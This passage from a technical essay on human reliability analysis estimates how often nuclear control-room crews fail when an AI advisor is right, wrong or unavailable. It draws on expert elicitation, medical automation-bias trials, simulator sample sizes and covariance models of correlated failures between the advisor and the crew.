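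The age of the numbers supports the objection. Boring and Gertman trace the HEPs in SPAR-H, and some of those in the decision trees, to THERP, a 1983 handbook. They also note that most HRA methods were designed for analogue control rooms. IDHEAS-ECA is better founded because most of its values come from the NRC's collection of human error data. But a multiplier of 1.1 in IDHEAS-ECA is often a placeholder for an effect that is supported by evidence but whose size has not been measured. One example is the multiplier for having no second person to check the work.

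Skogstad and colleagues also doubt that analysts will fully understand how an AI system affects its users. In SPAR-H, not knowing this can make an advisor look safe. An analyst who doesn't know enough to rate a factor chooses "insufficient information", which has the same multiplier as nominal, × 1. The crew's HEP with wrong advice would then be 0.042, the same as with no advisor, and the advisor would seem to cut the overall HEP by 46% instead of 16%.

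Their preferred solution, if analysts keep using methods of this type, is to create new factors for AI. *Report 5* proposes some, including the advisor's reliability, the operators' trust in it and the correctness of its recommendations. Not all of these belong in a conditional HEP. Splitting the event into three branches already fixes the correctness of the advice in each, so a separate factor for correctness would count it twice. Reliability still matters within a branch, but only because it affects how much the crew trusts the advisor.

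Park, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Advanced Human-System Interface Risk Analysis Based on Redundancy-guided Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis*, object, as Kang and colleagues did, that existing methods assume working equipment, although their own comparison of methods includes two exceptions, SPAR-H's level for misleading information and the decision trees' question about inaccurate indicators. They propose something close to the three-way split, giving each action one HEP for a working interface and another for a failed one, and using a fault tree to find how often the interface fails. For the displays of a Korean reactor design, they calculated a failure probability of 9.2 × 10⁻⁴. They left open which HRA method should supply the HEP for the failed case.

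### Asking experts

When no existing category fits, the analyst can ask people who know the plant and its crews. ATHEANA has a structured procedure for this, which Boring and Gertman set out in six steps:

1. The experts, who include operator trainers, discuss the failure and what could influence it.
2. They choose the most important influences and contexts.
3. Each expert independently estimates a probability distribution for the HEP.
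4. The experts explain their estimates to each other.
5. They discuss the differences, and each can revise the estimate.
6. They agree on a distribution for the risk model.

Independent estimates come first so that one dominant person can't set the answer for everyone. To help with the numbers, ATHEANA links words to probabilities: a "likely" failure has an HEP of 0.5, an "infrequent" one 0.1, an "unlikely" one 0.01 and an "extremely unlikely" one 0.001. For h_W, this scale is too coarse in the range that matters most, because it has no values between 0.1 and 0.5 or above 0.5.

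A concrete question to trainers would help, such as "The tube has broken in B, the radiation alarm on B is working, and the advisor names A. Out of 100 of your crews, how many would fail to isolate B in time?" The analyst could also ask separately how many would follow the advice, how many of those would recover, and how many would fail after rejecting it. Splitting the question shows which part of the answer draws on experience, because trainers have seen crews recover from mistakes but may never have seen one receive wrong AI advice.

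Using expert judgement would not depart far from the published methods, which already use it in places. A structured expert panel estimated the human error probabilities in the version of IDHEAS that Xing and colleagues describe. In IDHEAS-ECA, three experts set the multipliers for poorly prioritised work in 2021, and the NRC requires analysts who use these multipliers to document the uncertainty.

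For AI advice, that uncertainty can determine whether the advisor seems worth having. Suppose the experts are 90% confident that h_W lies between 0.2 and 0.8, with 5% on either side. An appendix to the NRC's guidance explains how to turn two such percentiles into a full distribution, but the analyst still has to choose its shape. The lognormal distribution, a common choice for small HEPs, would put about 1.5% of the probability above one, though an HEP cannot exceed one. Using a normal distribution for the logarithm of the odds, h_W / (1 − h_W), avoids this problem.

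In the original worked example, the overall HEP is 0.00515 + 0.02 × h_W. The experts' range for h_W gives an overall HEP between 0.009 and 0.021, compared with 0.02 for a crew without the advisor. The advisor raises the overall HEP if h_W is above about 0.74, which has a probability of about 10% under the log-odds distribution.

That calculation treats the 2% rate of wrong advice, p_W, as exact. If p_W instead follows a lognormal distribution with a 90% interval of 1% to 4%, independent of h_W, the probability of harm rises to about 22%. A risk model with many cut sets needs simulation to propagate this uncertainty. In each run, the software draws one value of h_W and uses it in every cut set that shares the same estimate, because if the experts were too optimistic, that error affects all of those cut sets. Drawing a new value for each cut set would let the errors cancel out and make the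 result look more certain than it is.

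## What do experiments show about people given right, wrong or withdrawn advice?

Expert judgement placed h_W anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. An experiment can narrow that range by giving people wrong advice and counting how many fail. The experimenters must report results for right and wrong advice separately for the results to be useful, because a combined success rate depends on how often they chose to make the advice wrong. Few control-room experiments do this, so most of the numbers below come from medicine.

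### Simulated control rooms

The closest nuclear example comes from the NRC's simulator programme. In *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 31 people with no plant experience work through a simulated loss of all alternating-current power. At each of 45 steps, an automated assistant gave an assessment that the participants had to approve or reject. The assistant was wrong at six steps, for example by reporting an open valve as shut. The participants knew it was highly reliable but not perfect.

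Watkins and colleagues counted the two kinds of error separately but reported one accuracy for both. That accuracy still gives an upper bound on h_W. In the checking tasks, the assistant was wrong at two of 17 steps and participants were right 94.4% of the time, so they averaged about 0.95 errors each. If all of these errors fell on the two steps with wrong assessments, h_W was 47%, and it was lower if some fell elsewhere. For power changes, with 20 steps, two wrong suggestions and 97.3% accuracy, the upper bound is 27%. A wrong suggestion there was a rate above 50 megawatts a minute, so participants could check it against a limit they had learned.

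The same experiment measures automation dependence, defined as the share of steps at which participants followed the assistant. For checking and power changes, the formula also counts correct rejections, which makes it identical to accuracy, so it can't be used as f, the probability of following wrong advice. Using the 94% as f would imply that nearly everyone follows wrong advice, when the real figure for checking is at most 47%.

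Process-plant experiments have mostly varied the amount of help rather than its quality. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which 92 people, split equally into four groups, worked with different levels of support, the highest of which included an AI advisor. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 people with and without AI support in the same kind of plant. Support improved performance and reduced workload, but they warn that it may lead to over-reliance. Such comparisons measure the advisor's overall effect at whatever error rate it had, so an analyst can't recover h_C or h_W from them.

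### Recent medical trials

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment in which 35 clinicians listened to short reports on injured patients and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or a neurosurgical intervention. In half of the cases, a simulated AI system showed its recommendations at the end of the report, and a quarter of these recommendations were wrong. The task resembles a plant disturbance in some ways, because experts worked under time pressure while information kept arriving.

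When clinicians saw the advice, their final answers were wrong in 69 of 203 decisions (34%) if the advice was right and in 34 of 71 (48%) if it was wrong. The second rate, h_W, is close to the 0.5 in the worked example, but the advice caused few of those 34 wrong answers. In 26 of them, the clinician had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared. In six more, the clinician first answered after seeing the advice, and in only two did the clinician change a right answer to a wrong one. Clinicians without AI support were wrong about 45% of the time, only slightly less often than those given wrong advice.

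These counts also give rough values for the two numbers that the KAIST team had to assume, both of which it set at 50%. Clinicians with a correct answer received wrong advice 31 times and kept their answer 29 times, so q was about 94%. Clinicians with a wrong answer received right advice 66 times and corrected their answer 15 times, so r was about 23%. With these values, a diagnosis system would have to be more than 97.4% reliable to help the KAIST team's skilled operator, instead of 99.25%. But the estimate of q rests on only two changed answers. The 95% interval for the share of right answers lost runs up to about 21%, and at 21% the system would again have to be more than 99.2% reliable.

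The gap between 34% and 48% is uncertain. When the researchers analysed all 408 decisions, they found no significant effect of the advice being right or wrong. They had also placed the wrong recommendations on borderline cases, which were already harder. In about a third of the decisions, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the three-way split, that advice counts as unavailable, even though the software was working.

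Advice had a larger effect in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with error-free advice and 76.1% in the group with some wrong advice.

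The second figure combines three cases with wrong advice and three with error-free advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with error-free advice, its physicians were right on 2 × 76.1 − 90.5 = 61.7% of the cases with wrong advice. That makes h_W about 0.38, four times the failure rate with error-free advice. Using the trial's adjusted difference of 18.3 points instead gives 0.46. Consulting the model was voluntary, so some physicians may have avoided an error only because they never looked at its advice.

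The largest recent study had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rate their concern about ten patients on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. These are changes in a rating, so they can't go into a risk model, but the study varied how wrong the advice was, which most trials don't. Notes pointing to the relevant patient data made little difference, even when they contradicted the prediction.

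### Older experiments

In an experiment reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez also reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. With the prompts, the readers missed far more of the cancers that the AI had missed than they did unaided. Stein cites an experiment in which trainee doctors read heart traces with a system that the researchers had made inaccurate.

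| People | Failures for comparison | Failures with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma clinicians | 34% with right advice | 48% |
| AI-trained physicians | 9.5% with right advice | 38% to 46% (estimated) |
| Least experienced radiologists | 20% with right advice | 80% |
| Most experienced radiologists | 18% with right advice | 55% |
| Breast-screening readers | 29% unaided | 61%, when the AI missed a cancer |
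| Trainee doctors reading heart traces | 43% unaided | 52% |

The breast-screening result supports counting a missed warning as wrong advice when an advisor only issues warnings. These readers were looking at the images anyway and still did worse when the software gave no warning.

Stein also describes a large randomised trial, across 13 US states, in which clinicians diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. If those effects held at any mixture of right and wrong advice, the AI would stop helping once it was wrong in 20% to 28% of cases (the lower figure is 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3)). In the worked example, the AI stopped helping at an error rate of about 3%. Medical trials can therefore make a tool look safe at error rates that would be harmful in a control room, because a crew that rarely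 fails can gain little from right advice but lose a lot from wrong advice.

In that trial, biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the nursing result, this suggests that an analyst shouldn't reduce h_W just because an advisor gives its reasons.

Stein's paper gives no failure rates for its aviation evidence, but the evidence is relevant to the expert panels discussed in the previous section. Pilots in realistic cockpit simulations followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their own earlier assessments. Some had told the researchers beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, and then did so in the simulator. Operators who are asked whether they would follow wrong advice may therefore give an h_W that is much too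 low, and trainers who have watched crews follow such advice are a better source.

### What carries over to a trained crew

The way an analyst carries a medical result into a plant model can matter more than the result itself. The most experienced radiologists failed 17.7% of the time with right advice and 54.5% with wrong advice. An analyst could use 0.545 directly as h_W, which in the worked example gives an overall HEP of 0.016, 20% lower than with no advisor. The analyst could instead use the change in odds. Wrong advice multiplied the radiologists' odds of failure by about 5.6, and applying that to a crew whose h_C is 0.005 gives an h_W of 0.027. The overall HEP in the worked example is then 0.0057, more than 70% lower than with no advisor.

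Multiplying the odds makes sense if wrong advice acts like one more misleading reading, which a skilled crew weighs against the others. But if the crew stops looking once it has the advice, it doesn't use its skill, and the multiplication isn't justified. Automation bias is by definition closer to this second case, so 0.027 is probably far too low.

I think the best quantity to transfer is the share of people whom wrong advice turns away from a right answer. The analyst can use it for f and take the rest from the plant. The table uses the earlier values for what happens next, a 90% chance of failing after following wrong advice and 10% after rejecting it:

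| People | Right answers lost to wrong advice | Resulting h_W |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma clinicians | 6% | 0.15 |
| Family doctors | about 34% | 0.37 |
| Most experienced radiologists | about 45% | 0.46 |
| Least experienced radiologists | about 75% | 0.70 |

The figures for family doctors come from *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012). Twenty-six doctors each prescribed for 20 written cases, first alone and then with advice that was wrong in six. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of the 156 cases with wrong advice, or 17.3%. They were right about half the time before the advice, so they lost roughly 34% of their right answers in these cases. For the radiologists, the table compares readings with right advice to readings with wrong advice, which somewhat overstates the loss if right advice had helped them.

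A range of 0.15 to 0.70 is hardly narrower than the experts' range, but part of the spread is probably due to when people saw the advice. Most of the trauma clinicians and all of the family doctors gave their own answer before they saw it. The radiologists apparently gave a single rating while they could see the suggestion. If this timing explains the difference, a plant could lower h_W by having the crew state its own diagnosis before the advisor shows one. The groups also differed in profession, task and experience, so only a direct comparison in a simulator could confirm the effect of timing.

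Experience helps in most of these studies but doesn't remove the problem. When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. In Goddard's study, doctors with more years in practice changed fewer answers, although the drop in harmful changes alone was not statistically significant. In the trial in Pakistan, people trained on AI still made mistakes, but every participant had the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Stein reports that aviation training works better when automation fails during the exercise than when instructors only warn that it might.

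Having several people in a control-room crew may offer less protection than it seems. In an experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. This result counts against the hopeful calculation for the KAIST model, in which a second operator independently caught half of the errors that the first one missed.

Emergency procedures are the biggest difference from the medical trials. The doctors had to reach a conclusion in their own way, whereas a procedure lists the readings the crew should check, so they can identify the right generator independently of the advice. This should lower h_W if the crew make the checks before acting on the advice, but the reduction is less certain if they have already accepted the advice and look for readings that fit it. *Biased decision making in realistic extra procedural nuclear control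 room scenarios* (Andersen et al., 2018) found this sort of confirmation bias among nuclear operators, and found that the existence and design of the procedures strengthened its effect. The scenarios went beyond what the procedures covered, so the result applies best to unusual accidents.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. A crew can check "the leak is in A" against two radiation monitors in seconds. Checking a prediction of when the core will be uncovered would take much longer, so I expect h_W to be higher for that prediction.

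*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites an experiment in which people who saw an AI prediction at the start of a task moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. These people were not experts and were predicting students' performance. The result still gives some support for assigning a lower h_W to a crew with three hours than to a crew with five minutes, but the reduction it supports is far smaller than the hundredfold one that SPAR-H can allow.

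### When wrong advice is rare

In most of these experiments, advice was wrong far more often than any plant would accept. The error rate was 13% in the NRC's simulator, 25% for the trauma clinicians, 30% for the family doctors and 50% for the physicians who received altered advice. Researchers set high error rates to collect enough failures, but this also changes what participants learn about the advisor. The trauma researchers chose 25% as a compromise, because a higher rate might have made people distrust the system.

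In Goddard's study, a doctor who saw the 20 cases in random order had over a 99% chance of meeting wrong advice within the first ten. A crew that has used an advisor in 50 scenarios, with a 2% chance of wrong advice in each, has a 36% chance of never having seen an error. If the chance of wrong advice is 0.1%, this rises to 95%. People can then come to accept output with little scrutiny because it has nearly always been right, which Stein calls learned carelessness.

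An h_W measured in an experiment with frequent errors may therefore be too low for the plant. The size of the correction is unknown, but if the experiment gives 0.5 and the true value for a crew that has seen no errors for years is 0.8, the advisor in the worked example is slightly harmful.

Other features of experiments may make people check advice less than they would in real work. Frequent errors make people warier only if they notice them, and doctors in an experiment may never learn which advice was wrong. Mistakes in an experiment also harm nobody. Stein cites evidence that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors with automation, so a licensed crew in a real emergency might check more than a volunteer does.

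Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define a habituation effect that an experiment would have to measure. It is the difference between people who have had advice on every decision so far and people who are getting it for the first time on the same decision. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed dealt with repeated exposure. They also cite experiments in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical of it later, so two studies with the same error rate could give different values of h_W just because the errors came in a different order.

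To represent a plant, an experiment should give wrong advice after a long run of right advice. Dratsch and colleagues did this on a small scale, starting with ten right suggestions. A training centre could do it over months by letting crews use the advisor in ordinary sessions and making it wrong once without warning. After that, the crew knows the advisor can be wrong, so its next response no longer shows how a crew that has seen no errors would act.

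The same sessions could also protect crews against wrong advice. If crews get wrong advice in one simulator session in ten, they will have recent experience of it no matter how reliable the advisor is in the plant. But they may also start to reject right advice, which could cancel the benefit, so trainers should count both how often crews follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

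### When the advisor is taken away

The simplest assumption about unavailable advice is that h_U equals h_0, meaning that a crew whose advisor has stopped does as well as one that never had an advisor. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect tests this by comparing people who lose advice after having it on every earlier decision with people who never had it.

Many experiments can't measure that difference because they switch the advice on and off for the same people. Some of the "unaided" decisions come from people who have just been using the advisor, so the measured failure rate is a mixture of h_0 and h_U. In the trauma experiment, for example, each clinician worked both with and without support, in varying order. Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people advice throughout and others none, while the rest start or stop receiving it at different times.

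The best-known evidence is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Endoscopists look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the video. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

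A detection rate cannot be used directly as an error probability, because many patients have no adenoma to find. If 40% of patients had one, the share of them whose adenomas were missed rose from 29% to 44%, so h_U was about 1.5 times h_0. If 50% had one, the share rose from 43% to 55%, a factor of about 1.3. The factor of 1.5 guessed in the worked example is at least compatible with the study.

But Sánchez points out that the procedures were not assigned at random, so a trend over time, the season or a different mix of patients could explain the drop instead of a loss of skill. For example, if doctors kept the AI for patients who seemed likely to have adenomas, the detection rate in the remaining patients would fall even if the doctors were as skilled as before. The association remained after adjusting for other recorded factors, but adjustment can't correct for unrecorded ones. The study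 also can't show whether the effect lasts. Sánchez's search found no other direct evidence on skill loss.

Evidence from the nuclear field is even more limited. Participants in Watkins and colleagues' experiment used computerised procedures, but there seems to be no published experiment in which crews relied on such procedures for years and then lost them. Endoscopists are also an imperfect guide to control-room crews, because they practise on patients all the time and a tool that does part of the search reduces that practice. Crews get nearly all their practice with tube ruptures in a simulator, where trainers can switch the advisor off as often as they like.

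I would treat h_U = h_0 as the optimistic case and test the model with higher values. For short breakdowns, the result hardly changes. With p_U at 1%, raising h_U from 0.03 to 0.10 adds 0.0007 to the overall HEP. The value of h_U matters far more if the plant has to withdraw the advisor for months, for example after an update goes wrong, because every action then depends on it.

### How many crews would an experiment need?

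Suppose a training centre gives wrong advice to 20 crews, once each, and ten fail to isolate the right generator. The estimate of h_W is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11. A 95% interval suited to small samples runs from 0.30 to 0.70. This is already narrower than the experts' range, and it comes from real crews using the real advisor.

The same 20 crews are far too few to measure h_C. Even if none failed with correct advice, the upper bound on h_C would be about 0.14, when the worked example requires a value around 0.005. By the rule of three, showing that h_C is below 0.005 takes about 600 trials without a failure. A crew has a reasonable chance of achieving that only if its true h_C is well below 0.005. The chance is 55% when h_C is 0.001 and 9% when it is 0.004. Measuring an h_C of 0.005 to within half its value would take about 3,000 trials.

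The wrong-advice number therefore takes far fewer trials to measure, and wrong advice also accounts for two thirds of the failures in the worked example. Comparing h_U with h_0 takes the most trials. Detecting a difference between 0.03 and 0.02 with the usual 80% chance of success would take about 3,800 trials in each group. Budzyń and colleagues could look for skill loss in 1,443 procedures only because the outcome they counted was common.

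The 20 crews must all be different. If an experimenter gave wrong advice five times each to four crews, the 20 results would carry less information than 20 independent ones, because some crews are more trusting than others. With a correlation of 0.3 between results from the same crew (an invented but plausible figure), they would be equivalent to 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about nine, independent results. The later trials would also involve crews that had already received wrong advice. Goddard's 520 prescriptions came from only 26 doctors, and Goddard warns that such totals ignore the variation between doctors.

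Estimating h_W roughly is also much easier than showing that a training course has lowered it. An experimenter would need about 93 crews with the training and 93 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30%. Few operators have that many crews, so plants with the same advisor would have to pool their results.

The most realistic source for h_C is ordinary simulator training. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes two databases, one American and one Korean, that record how licensed crews perform in this training. The Korean table for one reactor design has 45,000 rows, each recording whether a crew completed or failed a small task. The American database divides a tube rupture with a stuck relief valve into 14 parts, including identifying the ruptured generator and isolating it.

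Trainers could collect 600 trials with correct advice if they recorded the state of the advice alongside each result. Existing records can't replace these trials, because the Korean method assumes that the data come from crews with the same procedures and displays as the crew in the risk model, and records from before the advisor was introduced describe h_0. Even with new records, there would be few trials for each combination of conditions. The American system already distinguishes at least 60,000 combinations for each kind of mental task, and adding three states of advice would triple that number, so analysts would have to pool similar situations.

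One method that Kim and colleagues describe also lets an analyst combine a small experiment with an earlier estimate. The analyst decides how many trials the earlier estimate is worth and adds them to the new ones. Suppose IDHEAS-ECA gives an h_W of 0.51 and the analyst counts it as 10 crews. If 5 of 20 crews then fail with wrong advice, the new estimate is (0.51 × 10 + 5) / (10 + 20) = 0.34. Counting the earlier estimate as only 2 crews would give 0.27, so the analyst should choose the weight before seeing the results.

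## What if the advisor fails in the situations that are hardest for the crew?

An experiment that gives every crew wrong advice in the same scenario measures h_W for that scenario only. In a plant, the advisor's chance of being wrong and the crew's chance of failing both change from one accident to the next. If they rise together, wrong advice is most common when the crew is least able to catch it, and multiplying an average p_W by an average h_W underestimates the chance that the advice is wrong and the crew fails.

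### Why both might fail together

A failed sensor can mislead both the advisor and the crew. Suppose the tube has broken in generator B and the radiation monitor on B's steam line is stuck at a normal reading. An advisor that relies on the monitor may report an ordinary leak. A careful crew checks the advice against the same monitor, which seems to confirm it. The check, which normally lowers h_W, then makes the crew more confident in the wrong answer. Such failures can be rare overall but common when the crew has to act, as the KAERI sensor calculation showed.

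An accident can also be missing from both the crew's training and the advisor's. Developers train most diagnosis programs on simulated accidents, and crews practise in simulators too. If both sets of scenarios come from the same safety analysis, an accident missing from one is probably missing from the other. The crew and the advisor may then both misdiagnose it as an accident from their training, even when every instrument is working.

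Symptoms can be ambiguous even when the sensors work and the accident is familiar. Early in a small tube rupture, for example, pressure falls as it would in an ordinary leak, and the radiation readings may not have risen yet. A person or a program that has to decide at this point will often be wrong. People may also rely on the advice more than usual. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues argue in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009) that uncertainty can make operators rely on a computer even if they don't trust it, especially when they lack better sources of information.

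The causes need different remedies. A second radiation monitor helps when the first one sticks, but not when nobody has practised the accident. More practice does little when the crew can't yet tell a tube rupture from a leak by the symptoms. In that case they need time or a better measurement.

### One sensor on Flight 302

In the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which killed 157 people according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), one false sensor reading both triggered an automatic system, MCAS, and misled the pilots. MCAS differed from an advisor because it moved the aircraft's stabiliser itself, so the pilots had to counteract it, whereas a crew only has to disbelieve wrong advice. But if an advisor and the crew's instruments share a sensor, one false reading could likewise produce wrong advice and mislead the crew.

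Jafarli and Al-Douri describe what the pilots did next. The sensor had set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and the noise may have made it harder for them to talk. The procedure for that warning required them to switch off the autothrottle, but they left it on and the aircraft flew too fast. After MCAS pushed the nose down twice, they correctly cut power to the stabiliser, but by then the speed had made the manual wheel too hard to turn. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Their training had not covered MCAS, so they faced an unfamiliar failure as well as a false reading.

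Boeing's safety assessments relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) noted that the pilots' responses did not match these assumptions, and that official guidance gave no clear direction on how to allow for several alerts at once. How pilots respond to one unwanted movement is a poor guide to how they respond when the same fault has also set off a stall warning and corrupted a display. An h_W from a simulator session in which only the advice is wrong has the same weakness.

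### The covariance term

Suppose that, when the crew needs advice, the plant is in state s with probability π(s). In that state, the advice is wrong with probability p_W(s), and a crew with wrong advice fails with probability h_W(s). The overall probability that the advice is wrong and the crew fails is

E[p_W h_W] = Σ π(s) p_W(s) h_W(s)

where E means the average over plant states. Now write each quantity as its average plus a deviation:

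p_W(s) = E[p_W] + a(s)

h_W(s) = E[h_W] + b(s)

Multiplying these and averaging gives four terms:

E[p_W] E[h_W] + E[p_W] E[b] + E[h_W] E[a] + E[ab]

Deviations from an average always average to zero, so the two middle terms disappear. The last term is the covariance of p_W and h_W, which leaves

E[p_W h_W] = E[p_W] E[h_W] + Cov(p_W, h_W)

The covariance is positive if the advisor tends to be wrong in the states where crews handle wrong advice badly, and negative if it tends to be wrong in the states where crews easily catch its mistakes. It is zero if the advisor is equally likely to be wrong in every state, or if crews handle wrong advice equally well in every state.

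The other two branches also have covariances. For correct advice, the covariance is usually negative, because advice is correct less often in difficult states, where crews are also more likely to fail even with correct advice. This effect is small if such failures are rare.

### Ordinary and difficult states

The next example splits the base example into ordinary and difficult states. The new numbers are also invented, but they average to exactly the values used before. Advice is unavailable 1% of the time in both.

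| | Ordinary | Difficult | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | |
| Probability of wrong advice, p_W | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| HEP with wrong advice, h_W | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| HEP with correct advice, h_C | 0.003 | 0.023 | 0.005 |
| HEP with unavailable advice, h_U | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| HEP of a crew that never had the advisor, h_0 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Overall HEP with the advisor | 0.0076 | 0.126 | 0.0195 |

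The correct overall HEP is 0.0195, higher than the 0.0152 calculated from the averages alone. For wrong advice, the average of p_W × h_W is 0.9 × 0.0045 + 0.1 × 0.1045 = 0.0145, and the product of the averages is 0.01, so the covariance is 0.0045. The covariance for correct advice lowers the total by about 0.0002, and the covariance for unavailable advice is zero because p_U doesn't vary.

The advisor now cuts failures by less than 3%, down from an apparent quarter. It lowers the HEP from 0.010 to 0.0076 in ordinary states but raises it from 0.11 to 0.126 in difficult ones. If difficult states made up more than about 13% of cases, the advisor would raise the overall HEP.

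Even the 3% may be misleading, because failures in difficult states can have worse consequences. Other equipment may have failed too, leaving less to protect the core. In this example, the advisor increases the frequency of core damage if a crew failure is more than about 1.3 times as likely to lead to core damage in a difficult state as in an ordinary one. Alberdi and colleagues describe a medical equivalent in which an aid reduces the risk for the average patient but raises it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

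### Which cases should an experiment use?

The original three-way formula is still exact, despite the covariance, if h_W means the HEP in cases where the advice really is wrong. Difficult states account for 10% of all cases but 0.1 × 0.11 / 0.02 = 55% of the cases with wrong advice. The right h_W is therefore

0.45 × 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.725

With this value, the wrong-advice term is 0.02 × 0.725 = 0.0145, as it should be. The correct-advice HEP must be adjusted in the same way, which lowers it from 0.005 to 0.0048. The total is then 0.0195 with no covariance terms.

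The error comes from measuring h_W on the wrong mix of cases. A training centre might give 20 crews wrong advice to see how many fail. If its scenarios represent all accidents, 18 crews get an ordinary one and two get a difficult one. On average, 8.1 of the 18 and 1.9 of the two fail, which is 10 crews in total, so h_W is 0.5. If its scenarios represent the advisor's actual mistakes, nine crews get an ordinary one and 11 get a difficult one. On average, 4.05 of the nine and 10.45 of the 11 then fail, which is 14.5 crews in total, so h_W is 0.725.

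Studies that plant errors in otherwise normal cases, as several of the medical trials did, are likely to produce the lower value. Planting errors is useful because it separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the case's difficulty, but a risk model needs to include both.

Trainers could instead replay scenarios in which the advisor failed during testing. A good advisor may have failed in only a few, so trainers could also plant errors in ordinary and difficult scenarios, measure h_W separately for each, and weight the results by 45% and 55%. This takes more crews, but the separate values can still be used when the advisor changes. If developers halved the error rate in difficult states, the combined h_W would fall from 0.725 to 0.64 even though no crew had improved. An analyst who had measured only the combined value would have to measure it again.

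### Where the theory comes from

The covariance formula comes from research on whether separately written programs fail independently. Engineers sometimes use two or more versions of safety-critical software, for example in a reactor protection system where either version can trigger a shutdown. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 demands, and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same demand only once in a million demands.

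Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA report, showed why that is unlikely. They gave every possible input a difficulty, defined as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. Suppose two teams work without any contact. For any one input, knowing that the first program fails says nothing about the second. But for an input chosen at random, a failure of the first program suggests that the input is difficult, which makes a failure of the second more likely. The probability that both fail is

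(average difficulty)² + variance of the difficulty

A variance can't be negative, so programs of this kind fail together at least as often as independent ones would. They fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs. One makes up 99% of demands, and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program has a probability between 0.1 and 0.7 of failing on each of the other four, and it fails on 0.58% of demands overall. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands. In the example, both fail on 0.37%, more than 100 times as many. When one program fails on a demand, the other has a 64% chance of failing too.

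Knight and Leveson tested 27 real versions of a program on a million cases, in an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues also describe. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second opinion can therefore be useful even when its errors are correlated with those of the first, but an engineer can't calculate how useful it is by assuming independence.

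Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods. Each input has a separate difficulty for each method, since inputs that are difficult for one may be easy for the other. The variance then becomes a covariance, which can be negative, so versions could in theory be less likely to fail together than if they failed independently.

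An advisor and a crew resemble programs written by different methods, except that the crew sees the advice, while the programs never see each other's output. In a given plant state, h_W therefore depends on both the difficulty of the task and the influence of the wrong advice. The covariance formula allows for both, but it can't show how much of h_W comes from each.

### Evidence from breast screening

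Strigini and colleagues applied this theory to their breast-screening model. They write the reader's overall probability of missing a cancer as

E[h_C] + E[p_W] E[t] + Cov(p_W, t)

where t is h_W − h_C. This is the same result for a system with no unavailable branch. In their example of easy and difficult X-rays, leaving out the covariance would lower the miss rate from 18.9% to 17.5%. They also show that a trial with twice as many difficult X-rays would give a miss rate of 23.5% with the same readers and software, so a trial result has to be reweighted before anyone applies it elsewhere.

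Real data also show that people and software tend to fail on the same cases. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed a trial in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without software. It classed a cancer as difficult if at least half of the readers missed it without the software.

| | 45 easy cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
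|---|---|---|
| Software failed to mark | 18% | 73% |
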